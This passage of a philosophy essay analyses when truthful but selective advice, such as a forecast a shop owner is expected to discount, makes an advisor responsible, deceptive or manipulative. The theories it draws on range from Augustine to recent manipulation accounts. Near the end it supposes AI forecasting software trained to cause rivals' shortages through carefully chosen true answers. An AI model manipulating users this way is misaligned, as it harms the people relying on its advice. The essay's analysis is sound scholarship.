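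Sartorio's paper contains a good test of this defence. A chemical leak at a plant will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They can't contact each other. Both know what they are supposed to do, but both decide to keep reading their magazines. Each can truthfully say afterwards that pressing their own button would have achieved nothing, because the other worker didn't press theirs.

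If that excuse worked for one of them, it would work for both, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because two people neglected their jobs. Sartorio finds this unacceptable and concludes that each worker shares the responsibility. She then replaces one worker with a machine that jams and fails to press the second button. Now the remaining worker is to blame for not trying, but not for the explosion. The same goes for a bystander who watches a child drown without knowing that sharks would have stopped any rescue.

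Sartorio holds that the first worker's responsibility depends on whether a person or a machine failed in the other room, though she notes that Derek Parfit apparently thought it could not. She agrees that this makes no difference to causation. In both versions, she argues, the first worker's failure to press the button did not cause the explosion, because one button would never have been enough. If we counted such failures as causes, we would have to count almost any omission as a cause of almost anything that followed. Failing to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin would help to kill a plant in Argentina, because the plant would have lived if the umbrella had been carried and somebody had been disposed to respond by flying over to water it. The explosion's cause was that the two buttons were not pressed together. When both workers neglected their duty, each is responsible for that joint failure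 and therefore for the explosion.

In the shop, the advisor has to give the warning and the owner has to act on it. If the owner would have ignored it out of stubbornness, this looks like the case with two workers, and the advisor can't escape responsibility by pointing at the owner. Being certain that the owner would ignore the warning doesn't excuse the advisor either, since Sartorio still holds the first worker responsible when the second is completely determined to do the wrong thing. But if the supplier had only 50 units to sell, the owner couldn't have acted on the warning, as in the case where the second button is jammed, and the advisor is at most to blame for not trying.

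The comparison is imperfect because the second worker actually stays in the chair, whereas the owner has never had the chance to ignore the warning. The advisor is citing a refusal that the advisor has only predicted. The sharks never attacked anybody either, but an advisor can find out whether the owner would listen by giving the warning, which is much safer than testing whether sharks would attack.

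Usually the advisor is also less certain than the defence requires. If the warning had a 30% chance of raising the order from 50 to 60, the owner still loses three sales on average when it is left out, though not the full ten. The advisor who held back the warning because the owner might listen can't use this defence at all.

### Foreseeing a shortage and intending one

Even when silence makes an advisor partly responsible, the doctrine of double effect gives moral weight to whether the advisor intended the shortage or only foresaw it. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the doctrine at least as far back as Thomas Aquinas. Under its usual form, an act with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not aim at the bad effect as an end or as a means, and the good at stake is important enough to justify it.

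The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons store and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians on purpose, to frighten the enemy into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect think the first pilot may be justified where the second is not, because only the second uses the deaths to achieve a goal.

The advisor who withheld the warning so that the shop's shelf would empty resembles the second pilot, because the shortage is the means to the rival's extra sales.

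The advisor who has the same share in the rival but gives everybody the bare figure did not aim at the shortage, but that alone doesn't clear the advisor under the doctrine. The doctrine also requires a good enough reason for letting the bad effect happen, and saving one sentence isn't much of a reason. The same is true of the advisor who knew the owner's habit and had nothing to gain. A doctor who expects a patient to keep smoking is in a better position, because the doctor has given the clearest warning available and has nothing useful left to say. The advisor who had never dealt with the owner foresaw nothing and can be criticized only for failing to ask.

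Applying the doctrine requires some way to tell what a person intends. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) sets out an influential "planning theory", in which intentions are parts of partial plans that people fill in as they go. Someone who intends an outcome works out how to bring it about, adjusts if the plan falters, and rules out plans that would get in the way. Someone who only foresees the outcome, or even hopes for it, need not do any of this.

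If the owner phones back and says, "I'm starting to think you're right about 60," an advisor who wants the shop to run short has to make the owner doubt the forecast again, and might remark that forecasts are often too high. If an assistant offers to add a chart comparing the owner's past guesses with actual demand, this advisor needs a reason to refuse. The advisor would also have to turn down a bonus tied to the shop's sales or abandon the scheme to earn it.

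The advisor who gives everybody the bare figure would react differently, even with the same share in the rival. This advisor might be a little disappointed by the phone call but would do nothing about it and let the assistant add the chart. The two advisors without a share have no reason to steer the order down either. The one who knew the owner's habit would probably be pleased that the owner had changed course, and the one who had never met the owner expected an order of 60 from the start.

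The advisors differ in what they would do if things changed, so a recording of a single conversation can't reveal the differences. Definitions of intention for machines rely on similar comparisons. A single reaction can also mislead, since an honest advisor may call a forecast uncertain because it is. It would be more telling if the advisor raised doubts whenever the owner moved toward the right number and dropped them whenever the owner moved away.

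### What people call intentional

Ordinary judgments of intention do not follow this account closely. In the first experiment in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003), 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after learning that it will also affect the environment. The programme harms the environment in one version of the story and helps it in the other, but in both the chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

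A second experiment with 42 people replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he moved them intentionally, compared with 30% when it moved them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people rated blame for the bad side effects at an average of 4.8 out of 6 and praise for the good ones at 1.4.

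These were small groups of people who happened to be in a park, but the result has held up well. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger gap: 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the help intentional. People who thought the harm was intentional rated the chairman's blame at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.7 among those who did not. The gap was wider among people in managerial positions and narrower among first-generation immigrants, though both groups showed it.

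Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the everyday idea of doing something intentionally is partly moral. Another is that people say "intentionally" because they want to condemn the chairman and worry that "not intentionally" would sound like an excuse. A 2021 study by Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to confirm the second explanation. Participants tended to agree with a sentence saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally when it added that he harmed it knowingly and deserved blame.

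Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, doubted that people had really agreed with the first half of that sentence. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined or denied intention and blame. About 52% put "intentional and blameworthy" first, while 21% chose "not intentional, but knowing and blameworthy". In a follow-up with 250 people, participants answered much the same whether they saw the statements together or one at a time, even though seeing them together gave them other ways to express blame. This counts against the idea that they called the act intentional only to condemn him.

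The advisor with the share who gives everybody the bare figure resembles the chairman, and many onlookers would probably say that this advisor left the shop short intentionally. But that is an extrapolation, because the chairman acts, whereas the advisor leaves something out. The damage also follows from the chairman's decision without depending on a shop owner's free choice.

The findings are a reason for caution when an angry owner says, "You did that on purpose." If roadworks had kept customers away that week, 50 might have been the perfect order. The advisor would have said the same word for the same reasons, but nobody would have credited them with intentionally preventing unsold stock. People's confidence about what the advisor intended might therefore come partly from how badly the week went.

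The word "intentionally" may also cover more than one idea. Knobe points out that Bratman's theory allows that people sometimes bring about a side effect intentionally. On that view, the advisor could have caused the shortage intentionally even though it was not part of the advisor's plan.

### Earning from someone else's mistake

Two of the advisors knew the owner's habit, gave the bare figure and did not intend the shortage, but only one of them had a share in the rival. If that share did not affect what this advisor said, it is hard to see how it could make the advisor more responsible for the shortage. In Blomberg's account, the amount of blame depends on the ill will or indifference that a person's conduct expresses, and both advisors showed the same indifference to how the owner's week would go.

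People often profit when others ignore their advice. A dentist who tells patients to floss earns more from those who don't, and we don't hold the dentist responsible for their cavities. Our judgment would change if the dentist had noticed that patients start flossing after seeing their X-rays, and had then stopped showing patients the X-rays. The income from fillings would then explain an otherwise puzzling decision.

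An advisor's stake in a client's failure is mainly evidence about motive, and it is fairly weak evidence without other support. One way to check is to look at how the advisor treats other clients. If the advisor explains averaging to shops that don't compete with the rival, but not to this one, the claim "I give everybody only the figure" is false.

An advisor with a stake in a competitor should tell the owner about it before giving the number, because the owner needs to know this to decide how much weight to put on the advice. The advisor also has more reason to question their own habits, because it is easy to see brevity as professional when they profit from it.

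However, disclosure might make the outcome worse. The owner who learned about the share cut the order to 35, the worst result of all. An advisor who discloses a stake should also give the owner a way to check the number. Selling the share, or letting someone else advise the shop, would be better still.

What the advisor owes afterwards is less clear. Suppose that the ten missed sales cost the owner £80 in profit and the advisor's share in the rival brings in £20. Paying the owner £80 would make good the loss, and that seems right for the advisor who engineered the shortage. Handing over the £20 would only give up the gain. The advisor who foresaw the shortage and saved a sentence has a weaker claim to that £20 than the dentist has to the income from fillings, because the dentist gave the warning that mattered. Giving it up would also remove the temptation to save the same sentence next week.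 But I know of no simple principle — 

legal or moral — that would fix the amount in every case.

### When the listener is right to be wary

The case for the advisor treats the owner's discount as a mistake that the owner is free to avoid. But if the owner can't tell whether the advisor is honest, discounting may be the best available response. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, model this situation with AI advice in mind. A decision maker hears from an advisor who reports truthfully with a known probability α and otherwise may say anything at all. The decision maker wants the best guaranteed result, assuming that a dishonest advisor would do as much damage as possible:

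guaranteed result = α × (result with an honest advisor) + (1 − α) × (worst result with a dishonest one)

Dworczak and Smolin show that the decision maker's best policy is to pick a range of claims to take at face value, which they call a trust region. If the advisor claims something more extreme, the decision maker acts as if the claim had been at the edge of that range. This limits the damage a liar can do with an extreme claim, but it also means the decision maker responds too little to an honest one.

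A simple version of the shop shows how this works. Suppose the owner thinks that customers will want either 20 or 60 units, with equal probability, and that the cost of a wrong order grows with the square of the error. Without advice, the owner would order 40. The advisor knows which it is and says "60". The owner's best order is then:

order = 40 + 20 × (2α − 1), if α is at least one half

If the owner is certain that the advisor is honest, the best order is 60. If the owner is 90% sure, it is 56. At 75%, which leaves a one in four chance that the advisor is out to harm the shop, the best order is exactly 50, the same as the owner's order in the running example. At 50% or less, the owner should ignore the advice and order 40. In problems with more than two possibilities, Dworczak and Smolin find that advice can be worth using at lower levels of trust, sometimes as low as one divided by the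 number of possibilities.

The distrustful owner who cuts the order to 35 gets no such support. When there are two possibilities, the best policy never moves against the advice, however unlikely the advisor is to be honest. If an owner reliably did the opposite, a dishonest advisor could easily cause harm by telling the truth.

The model is harsher than most real situations. An advisor with a small share in a rival is not trying to ruin the shop regardless of the consequences, and few owners could estimate α. The owner in the example also averages everybody's advice, so the habit may match the best policy here only by luck. Still, it is unfair to fault someone for a response that a careful person in the same position could have chosen. A reasonable precaution also fits poorly with Hart and Honoré's idea of an intervention that takes over responsibility, because such precautions are among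 the normal conditions in which people give advice.

An honest advisor whom the owner has no way to verify can fairly say that a warning would have been useless. The owner has good reason to discount the advice and neglects no duty by ignoring it, so the case is like the one in which the second button is jammed. But if the owner is wary because of the advisor's share in the rival, the advisor helped to create that distrust, and could have removed it by selling the share or offering evidence that the owner could check.

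## Can truthful advice deceive or manipulate?

An advisor whom the listener distrusts can do harm by telling the truth. Augustine imagined such a case in *On Lying*, some 1,600 years ago. A man knows that robbers are waiting on a certain road, and he is talking to a traveller who thinks he is a liar. He says that there are robbers on the road because he expects the traveller to conclude that it is safe and run into them. Augustine compares him with a second man in the same position who wants to protect the traveller. The second man says that the road is clear, so the traveller stays away.

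Augustine asks which of them lied. He tries four definitions of a lie, and between them they give every possible answer.

| If lying means... | Man who tells the truth to do harm | Man who tells a falsehood to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what one believes to be false | Has not lied | Has lied |
| Saying anything in order to deceive | Has lied | Has not lied |
| Wanting something false, either in one's words or in what the listener believes | Has lied | Has lied |
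| Saying what one believes to be false in order to deceive | Has not lied | Has not lied |

Augustine doesn't choose between the definitions, but he readily decides who did wrong. The man who told the truth sinned, because he sent somebody into the hands of robbers. The other man did not sin, and may even have done good. Augustine also sees that this verdict depends on the harm, and that someone could reverse the stories. He writes that some people would have killed themselves if they had believed the truth about what happened to their families, and that a false belief saved them.

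He advises people to avoid the puzzle by saying only what they believe and wanting the listener to believe exactly that, which isn't lying on any of the four definitions. This is a useful test for the shop. The advisor who says "60" so that the distrustful owner will order 35 fails, because the plan depends on the owner not believing the number. The advisor who held back the warning about averaging also fails, because the plan needs the owner to believe "60" only halfway. An advisor who says "80" to produce an order of 60 fails for the same reason as the man who saved the traveller. But the advisor who gives everybody the bare figure passes, even with a share in the rival, because this advisor isn't trying to make the owner believe anything else. The test therefore detects a kind of insincerity, which can be well meant, but not carelessness.

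### Deceiving with the truth

The most widely accepted modern definition is close to Augustine's fourth: a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. James Edwin Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) that neither of Augustine's men lied by this definition. The first man's trick is a double bluff, which means telling the truth and expecting the listener to take it for a lie. Mahon illustrates it with a joke that was reputedly Sigmund Freud's favourite. On a train from Moscow, a traveller says he is going to Pinsk. His companion calls him a liar for saying Pinsk to make people think he was going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk.

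The speaker in a double bluff is trying to deceive, whether or not the bluff counts as a lie. A minority of philosophers would call it one. Sissela Bok, for instance, defines lying as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated".

In Mahon's *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, the type of bluff depends on what the speaker thinks the listener believes. A speaker who expects to be trusted can use an ordinary bluff, which is a falsehood. If the listener secretly distrusts the speaker, the speaker can use a double bluff, which is the truth. Once the listener has revealed the distrust, they may expect a double bluff, so the speaker can deceive them with a falsehood again (a triple bluff). The advisor's plan for the distrustful owner is therefore rather fragile, because it relies on the owner keeping quiet about having heard of the advisor's share in the rival. If the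 owner says, "I know you own part of that shop," the advisor can no longer be sure that "60" will produce an order of 35.

People can also deceive a trusting listener by telling the truth. In an example Mahon takes from two linguists, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering, and it works because John assumes Mary would have mentioned a date.

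Palters and double bluffs therefore wrong people in different ways. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that lying, unlike other deception, is a breach of faith, since the liar invites trust and then betrays it. Mary does something similar without lying. The advisor who says "60" to get the distrustful owner to order 35 can't betray the owner's trust, because the owner never gave it. That advisor's fault is much closer to the one Augustine found in the man on the road, who used a true statement to bring harm on somebody.

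The owner who averages is in a position more like John's. Someone who hires an advisor to help with an order can reasonably assume the advisor will mention anything likely to leave the shelf empty. If the owner asks, "Is there anything else I should know?" and the advisor answers, "Sixty is a very solid number," the advisor is paltering. The case is less clear if the owner asks nothing and the advisor adds nothing. On the usual definition, nobody can lie by keeping silent, although some psychologists count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. It is also hard to say what the advisor has deceived the owner about, since the owner's estimate of demand has risen from 40 to about 50, which is closer to the truth.

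Ignored advice deceives nobody about demand, because deceiving someone means getting them to believe something false, whereas a person can lie without being believed.

### What makes influence manipulative

A true statement can also steer people without giving them a false belief. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised 2026), notes a worry that even purely factual information could be manipulative because somebody has to select the facts. Whether that is right depends on what manipulation is. The advisor who says "60" to get an order of 35 is a good case to start with, because almost everyone would want to call it manipulation.

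*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defends the influential view that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But the distrustful owner hears the number clearly and knows that the advisor hopes to affect the order. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) suggests that what has to stay hidden could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message. With a little reflection, the owner could notice that distrust was affecting their decision, but they couldn't easily discover that the advisor was relying on it. If a hidden plan is enough for manipulation, the advisor is manipulating the owner.

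The usual objection to the hidden-influence view is that a lot of manipulation happens in the open. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parents know what the teenager is doing. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have replied that manipulators hide their intentions, or at least keep them deniable, but the teenager's intentions are obvious too. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view for this kind of reason, while granting that it conveniently separates manipulation from coercion, which is always open. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes Susser and colleagues' further claim that manipulation takes away people's autonomy, and argues that a fully autonomous person can be manipulated. The distrustful owner, who thinks carefully and decides freely, could well be an example.

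Noggle starts from the idea that manipulation is a kind of trick. In a 1996 paper, he argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulators try to make other people's fall short of those standards as the manipulators see them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the decision. The advisor knows that demand will be 60 and wants the owner to think it will be below 40, so this is a straightforward case of manipulation on Noggle's account.

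Nagging and peer pressure are also a problem for the view that manipulation is trickery, because they don't seem to trick anybody. Noggle's 2025 book responds with a broader account, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes. On this account, giving in to pressure against your better judgment is also a mistake, so the parents who buy the phone to get some peace have made one. Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure always works by inducing mistakes. Klenk raises a different objection in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, using the example of a politician who wins votes with excellent arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, although they make no mistake in accepting good arguments. Noggle could reply that she is merely a hypocrite.

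Other philosophers look at how people respond to reasons. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, though it can leave the target's rationality intact. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do either the wrong thing or the right thing for a wrong reason. Renzo also thinks that manipulators use a person's ability to reason as a tool, which fits the distrustful owner well. The advisor's scheme depends on the owner asking why someone with a share in the rival would recommend a large order.

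Noggle's main worry about such accounts is that "reasons" can mean several things. The demand for 60 units is a reason to order 60, whether or not the owner knows about it. But the owner also has evidence that the advisor is biased, and one could say that an owner who acts on it is responding to reasons perfectly well. This ambiguity matters less in the shop than it might elsewhere, because the owner falls short on either reading. Suspicion can justify giving the advice little or no weight, but it doesn't justify moving in the opposite direction, as Dworczak and Smolin's model showed. Renzo argues that his account also covers manipulation for someone's own good, because even a manipulator who serves the target's ends imposes an end on a person who was entitled to choose. An advisor who invents a street festival to get the owner to place the right order does this.

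Marcia Baron thinks that manipulation requires only "a combination of intent and recklessness", meaning that someone aims to get another person to do what they want and is reckless about how they do it. They needn't plan to mislead anyone, or even realise what they are doing. Kate Manne offers the example of Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts and makes them feel guilty, without consciously meaning to. Philosophers who think that manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan manipulates anybody, but they would then have to say the same about young children and about adults who manipulate out of habit. Baron does think that manipulation requires some aim. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report in *Online manipulation* that she finds something odd about the apology "I'm so sorry I manipulated you, I didn't mean to."

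Klenk drops the requirement that the manipulator intend to damage anyone's thinking. In his view, manipulators want a certain effect and don't choose their method because it reveals reasons to the other person. This explains why the politician seems manipulative, since she would have used bad arguments if they had won more votes. It also covers nagging, guilt trips and lies, but it may cover too much. Klenk accepts that dressing up for a job interview isn't manipulation, yet most candidates choose a suit because it makes a good impression, and few ask whether it gives the employer a reason to hire them. Klenk could answer that the suit does reveal a relevant fact, that the candidate takes the job seriously, but then whether wearing it is manipulative depends largely on whether the candidate chose it for that reason.

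Perhaps no definition of manipulation will work. In a 2025 book, Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that an act counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites the cluster. Features that strengthen the resemblance include getting into someone's head, exploiting their psychological weaknesses, concealing what one is doing and having effects they don't want. The plan to get an order of 35 has all of these features.

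Philosophers disagree about whether advice that counts as manipulation is therefore wrong. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't wrong as such, because its instances share no feature that would make them all wrong. He counts many harmless ways of smoothing over social awkwardness as manipulation. Noggle objects that we normally use the word to criticise, and Cohen answers that the worst examples have given manipulation a bad name. The boundaries of manipulation are also unclear, but Jongepier and Klenk suggest that we can still study it. They borrow the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell's observation that geologists study mountains even though nobody can give exact conditions for being one.

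Sophie Gibert doubts that we need to settle any of this to decide who has done wrong. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right against interference. A basketball player who taunts an opponent into taking bad shots worsens the opponent's reasoning, but in her view wrongs nobody.

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, gives a case of truthful manipulation. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert's explanation is that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and any theory she adopted would have to forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation. This criticism has less force when the advisor is paid, because the client's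 right to honest help then comes from their agreement and doesn't depend on a theory of manipulation.

### An order of 50

The accounts largely agree about the advisor who wants the owner to reverse the advice, but disagree about the one who held back the warning so that the owner would order 50. The table lists the verdicts on both, and on a third advisor who says "60" knowing that the owner will order 40 whatever anyone says.

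| Manipulation is... | Reversed: order of 35 | Discounted: order of 50 | Ignored: order of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if a hidden plan is enough | Doubtful | No |
| An induced mistake (Noggle) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Interference with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Deliberate failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Probably | No |
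| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | Yes | Probably | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resemblance to clear cases (Cohen) | Clear case | Borderline | Hardly |
| Wrong only if it breaches another right (Gibert) | Wrong | Depends on what the advisor agreed to do | A breach is possible, but not by manipulation |

One reason to doubt that discounted advice is manipulative is that silence would have led to a worse order. The averaging was the owner's own mistake, and the advisor did nothing to encourage it. It's odd to say that the advisor interfered with the owner's efforts to respond to reasons by supplying the best reason the owner had. Some information was hidden from the owner, but the owner heard and understood the number that influenced the order.

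The accounts that count this as manipulation look at how the advisor chose what to say. Klenk's gives the clearest result. The advisor wanted an order of 50, and the number 60 is no reason to order 50. Someone who cared about showing the owner the relevant reasons would be very unlikely to stop at exactly the point where the owner would go wrong. An advisor who gives everybody the bare figure isn't trying to produce any particular order, so they may be a poor advisor without being manipulative. Baron's earlier work suggests that this failing is the opposite vice to manipulativeness. She treats manipulativeness as steering other people too much, and its opposite as holding back advice that could help them. The advisor who held back the warning on purpose combined the two vices by withholding help in order to steer the owner.

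A small change to the example makes the comparison with silence less convincing. Suppose the owner hesitates, and the advisor remarks that people usually do better when they average advice with their own estimate. This is true, but the advisor says it to keep the owner from ordering 60, and it works. Now the advisor has encouraged the mistake, hidden the purpose of the remark and exploited the owner's respect for evidence. Every account in the table that gave a doubtful verdict would now give grounds for calling this manipulation, although the advisor has still said nothing false. Yet the owner orders 50, just as an owner who never hesitated would have done if the advisor had said nothing about averaging. It is hard to believe that the advisor who speaks is a manipulator and the one who stays silent is not, merely because the silent advisor's client happened not to hesitate.

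Not every disappointing order is a sign of manipulation. Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who called a range of sales practices manipulative. She thought they had inferred manipulation from people buying things Akerlof and Shiller wouldn't have bought, and that this showed contempt for poorer customers.

### Advice that changes nothing

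Advice that the listener wholly ignores seems unable to manipulate them, because it influences nothing. Klenk similarly concludes that, on the hidden-influence view, if the Trojans had left the wooden horse outside their walls, the Greeks would only have attempted to manipulate them.

A failed attempt to manipulate can still be bad. Suppose the advisor says "60" hoping the owner will order 35, but has misjudged the owner, who ignores the number and orders 40. The advisor didn't manipulate the owner but did try to, and Noggle's 1996 definition describes manipulative action as an attempt. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates what it takes to manipulate from what it takes to be manipulated, and here the answers could differ. An advisor who fully expects the owner to ignore the number isn't trying to influence the order. This advisor may want the shop to run short, and may be to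 blame for not giving a message that would have worked, but isn't manipulating the order.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it's easy to misapply to advice that only looks ignored. The owner who orders 40 after hearing "60" might have phoned the supplier for advice if the advisor had stayed silent. Having consulted one expert, the owner feels that the matter has had enough attention and doesn't call. If the supplier would have persuaded the owner to order 60, the shop lost 20 sales because the advisor's number replaced advice that would have worked. An advisor who foresaw this and spoke up for that reason has influenced the order, even though the owner never seriously considered the number.

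### Advice for the record

Advice can also influence something else without changing the order. Suppose the advisor knows the owner will order 40 units regardless, but still emails, "My forecast for next week is 60 units." The advisor is really writing for the owner's business partner, who will want to know on Monday why the shelf was empty.

Mahon's entry on lying describes a comparable trick that uses a falsehood. Two criminals know that the FBI is listening to their call, and one mentions a midnight pick-up so that the agents will believe it. On the usual definition he doesn't lie to the agents, because he isn't speaking to them, but he is trying to deceive them. The advisor does the same with a true statement. The partner reads the email and wrongly concludes that the advisor did what they could to prevent the shortage. If the partner renews the advisor's contract for that reason, the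 advisor has manipulated the partner with advice that had no effect on the owner.

Many people keep records for good reasons. A doctor notes in a patient's file that she advised him to stop smoking, partly to protect herself, but also because the next doctor ought to know. The note is honest if it gives its readers an accurate picture of what happened. One way to test whether the advisor's email is honest is to imagine the partner also reading the advisor's private notes. If the advisor wrote, "Will ignore this, as always. Has never seen last year's missed sales, which might change things," the email was misleading, and the advisor would have good reason to hide the notes. If the advisor wrote, "Showed the missed sales again, no luck," the partner would learn nothing embarrassing.

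The owner may reread the email after a bad week and could easily think, "I was told, so this is entirely my fault," without ever asking what else the advisor knew. That belief would be faulty in Noggle's sense because it leaves out the advisor's part in the shortage, but whether this is manipulation depends on whether the advisor was trying to cause that reaction.

A patient advisor could also use ignored advice to earn trust for a later lie. Suppose that the owner orders 40 units for four weeks running while the advisor correctly forecasts demand of 60 each time. Staff count the customers who leave without the product, so the owner learns that the advisor was right. In the fifth week the owner promises to order whatever the advisor recommends, and the advisor says "30". Customers want 60 again, so the shop loses 30 sales, when it would have lost only 20 if the owner had ignored the advice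 and ordered 40. The advisor gave up nothing by telling the truth for four weeks, because the owner was never going to act on those forecasts, and their accuracy persuaded the owner to trust the false one.

Noggle's entry opens with a list of manipulative tactics, one of which is to make people doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's. This case differs because the owner had every reason to doubt their own guesses, and a record of accurate forecasts really is evidence of skill. The owner's mistake was to take it as evidence of honesty too. It therefore seems better to say that the advisor manipulated the owner over the whole five weeks than through any single forecast. When the advisor formed the plan also matters, because an advisor who thought of it only in the fifth week told the truth for four weeks and then lied.

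Honest advisors also gain trust when events prove them right, as they should. But someone who relies on an advisor's past predictions should ask whether the advisor had anything to lose by telling the truth at the time.

### Using somebody's habits

An advisor might object that they did nothing to the owner's mind and simply worked with the owner's existing habit of averaging. The philosopher Joel Rudinow published a relevant example in 1978. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist on duty to admit him. She sees through the act, but her hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police ask her to admit. The man tricked the officer, but he got the psychiatrist to do what he wanted without tricking her.

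The political scientist William Riker called this second kind of manoeuvre heresthetic, which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". For example, a legislator who wants to kill a popular bill may add an amendment that makes it unacceptable to its supporters. This can work without anyone believing anything false. Some philosophers, including Claudia Mills, prefer to reserve the word "manipulation" for attempts to change what goes on in a person's head, but these are hard to separate from attempts to change the person's surroundings. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago deceives Othello by moving a handkerchief to a place where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

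The owner's averaging works a little like the hospital's rule, since the advisor supplies a number and can predict the resulting order. But the psychiatrist knows what the rule makes her do, dislikes it and can't change it, while the owner could stop averaging at any moment but doesn't know there is a reason to. The advisor could explain that reason in a single sentence, so the advisor can't claim, as a legislator might about an amendment that everybody can read, to be merely playing by the rules.

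Even so, using a known habit can't be enough for manipulation. Suppose a manager reads only the first two lines of any email, and two employees who know this each write to say that a machine is unsafe. One puts the news in the first line so that the manager will see it, and the other puts it in the ninth paragraph so that the manager won't. Both emails contain the same true statements and both employees use the same habit, but only the second employee is manipulating the manager. The first uses the habit to inform the person who needs to know. Likewise, an advisor who opens with the warning about averaging because she knows that the owner averages is using the habit honestly.

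Rudinow's definition doesn't quite settle the matter. He thinks people manipulate when they use deception or play on a supposed weakness. Averaging advice with one's own guess is usually sensible, but it becomes a weakness when someone who knows both the right answer and the owner's guess decides to let the owner average them.

The advisor might also argue that setting off the owner's habit was unavoidable, since the owner averages every number anyone mentions. Defenders of nudges (small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as putting the salad at eye level) sometimes argue similarly that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Noggle answers with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who is on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the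 advisor couldn't give a bare number without setting off the averaging, but didn't have to choose the words because they would cause a shortage.

Some advisors go further and create the conditions for owners to average the advice with their own guess. An owner with no figure in mind has nothing to average, so an advisor who wants a low order could ask the owner to write down a guess before hearing the forecast. This is sometimes good practice, because it stops people from simply agreeing with an expert. But an advisor who does it only with shops that compete with the rival is doing it to keep their orders low.

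## How do definitions written for AI systems treat such advice?

People who want to know why a human advisor left out a warning can read the advisor's emails, question colleagues and draw on their own experience of temptation. These methods work poorly for an AI system that tells a shop owner to order 60 units, because nobody has settled whether such a system wants anything, and its explanation could be wrong or dishonest. AI researchers have therefore written definitions of intention and manipulation that depend on what a system could have done, what it predicts and how it behaves when circumstances change.

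An AI advisor could easily be trained in a way that rewards the shop's failure. The company that owns the rival might sell forecasting software to competing shops and train it to increase the company's profits. If the software learned which true answers lead to empty shelves, it would not need to state anything false.

### Intention without a human mind

Most serious crimes require intention, so there may be nobody to convict when a trading program learns on its own to do something criminal. Its developers may not have intended the crime, and the law doesn't treat the program as able to intend anything. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) argues that intention needn't require a human brain. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, bee colonies compare possible nest sites before they move, and courts already attribute crimes to companies.

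Ashton thinks an algorithm's intent may be easier to judge than a person's. A trial judge once told a jury that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended, but engineers can sometimes read an algorithm's predictions directly. This is less true of language models, which rarely contain an explicit list of predictions.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out that other researchers often avoid the word "intention", or write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something without explaining what that means. They propose a definition of intention that an observer can test by watching a system's behaviour. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, leave intention out of their definition of manipulation, partly because nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system has it. They argue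 that asking the system wouldn't help because we wouldn't know whether to trust the answer.

### Foresight plus benefit

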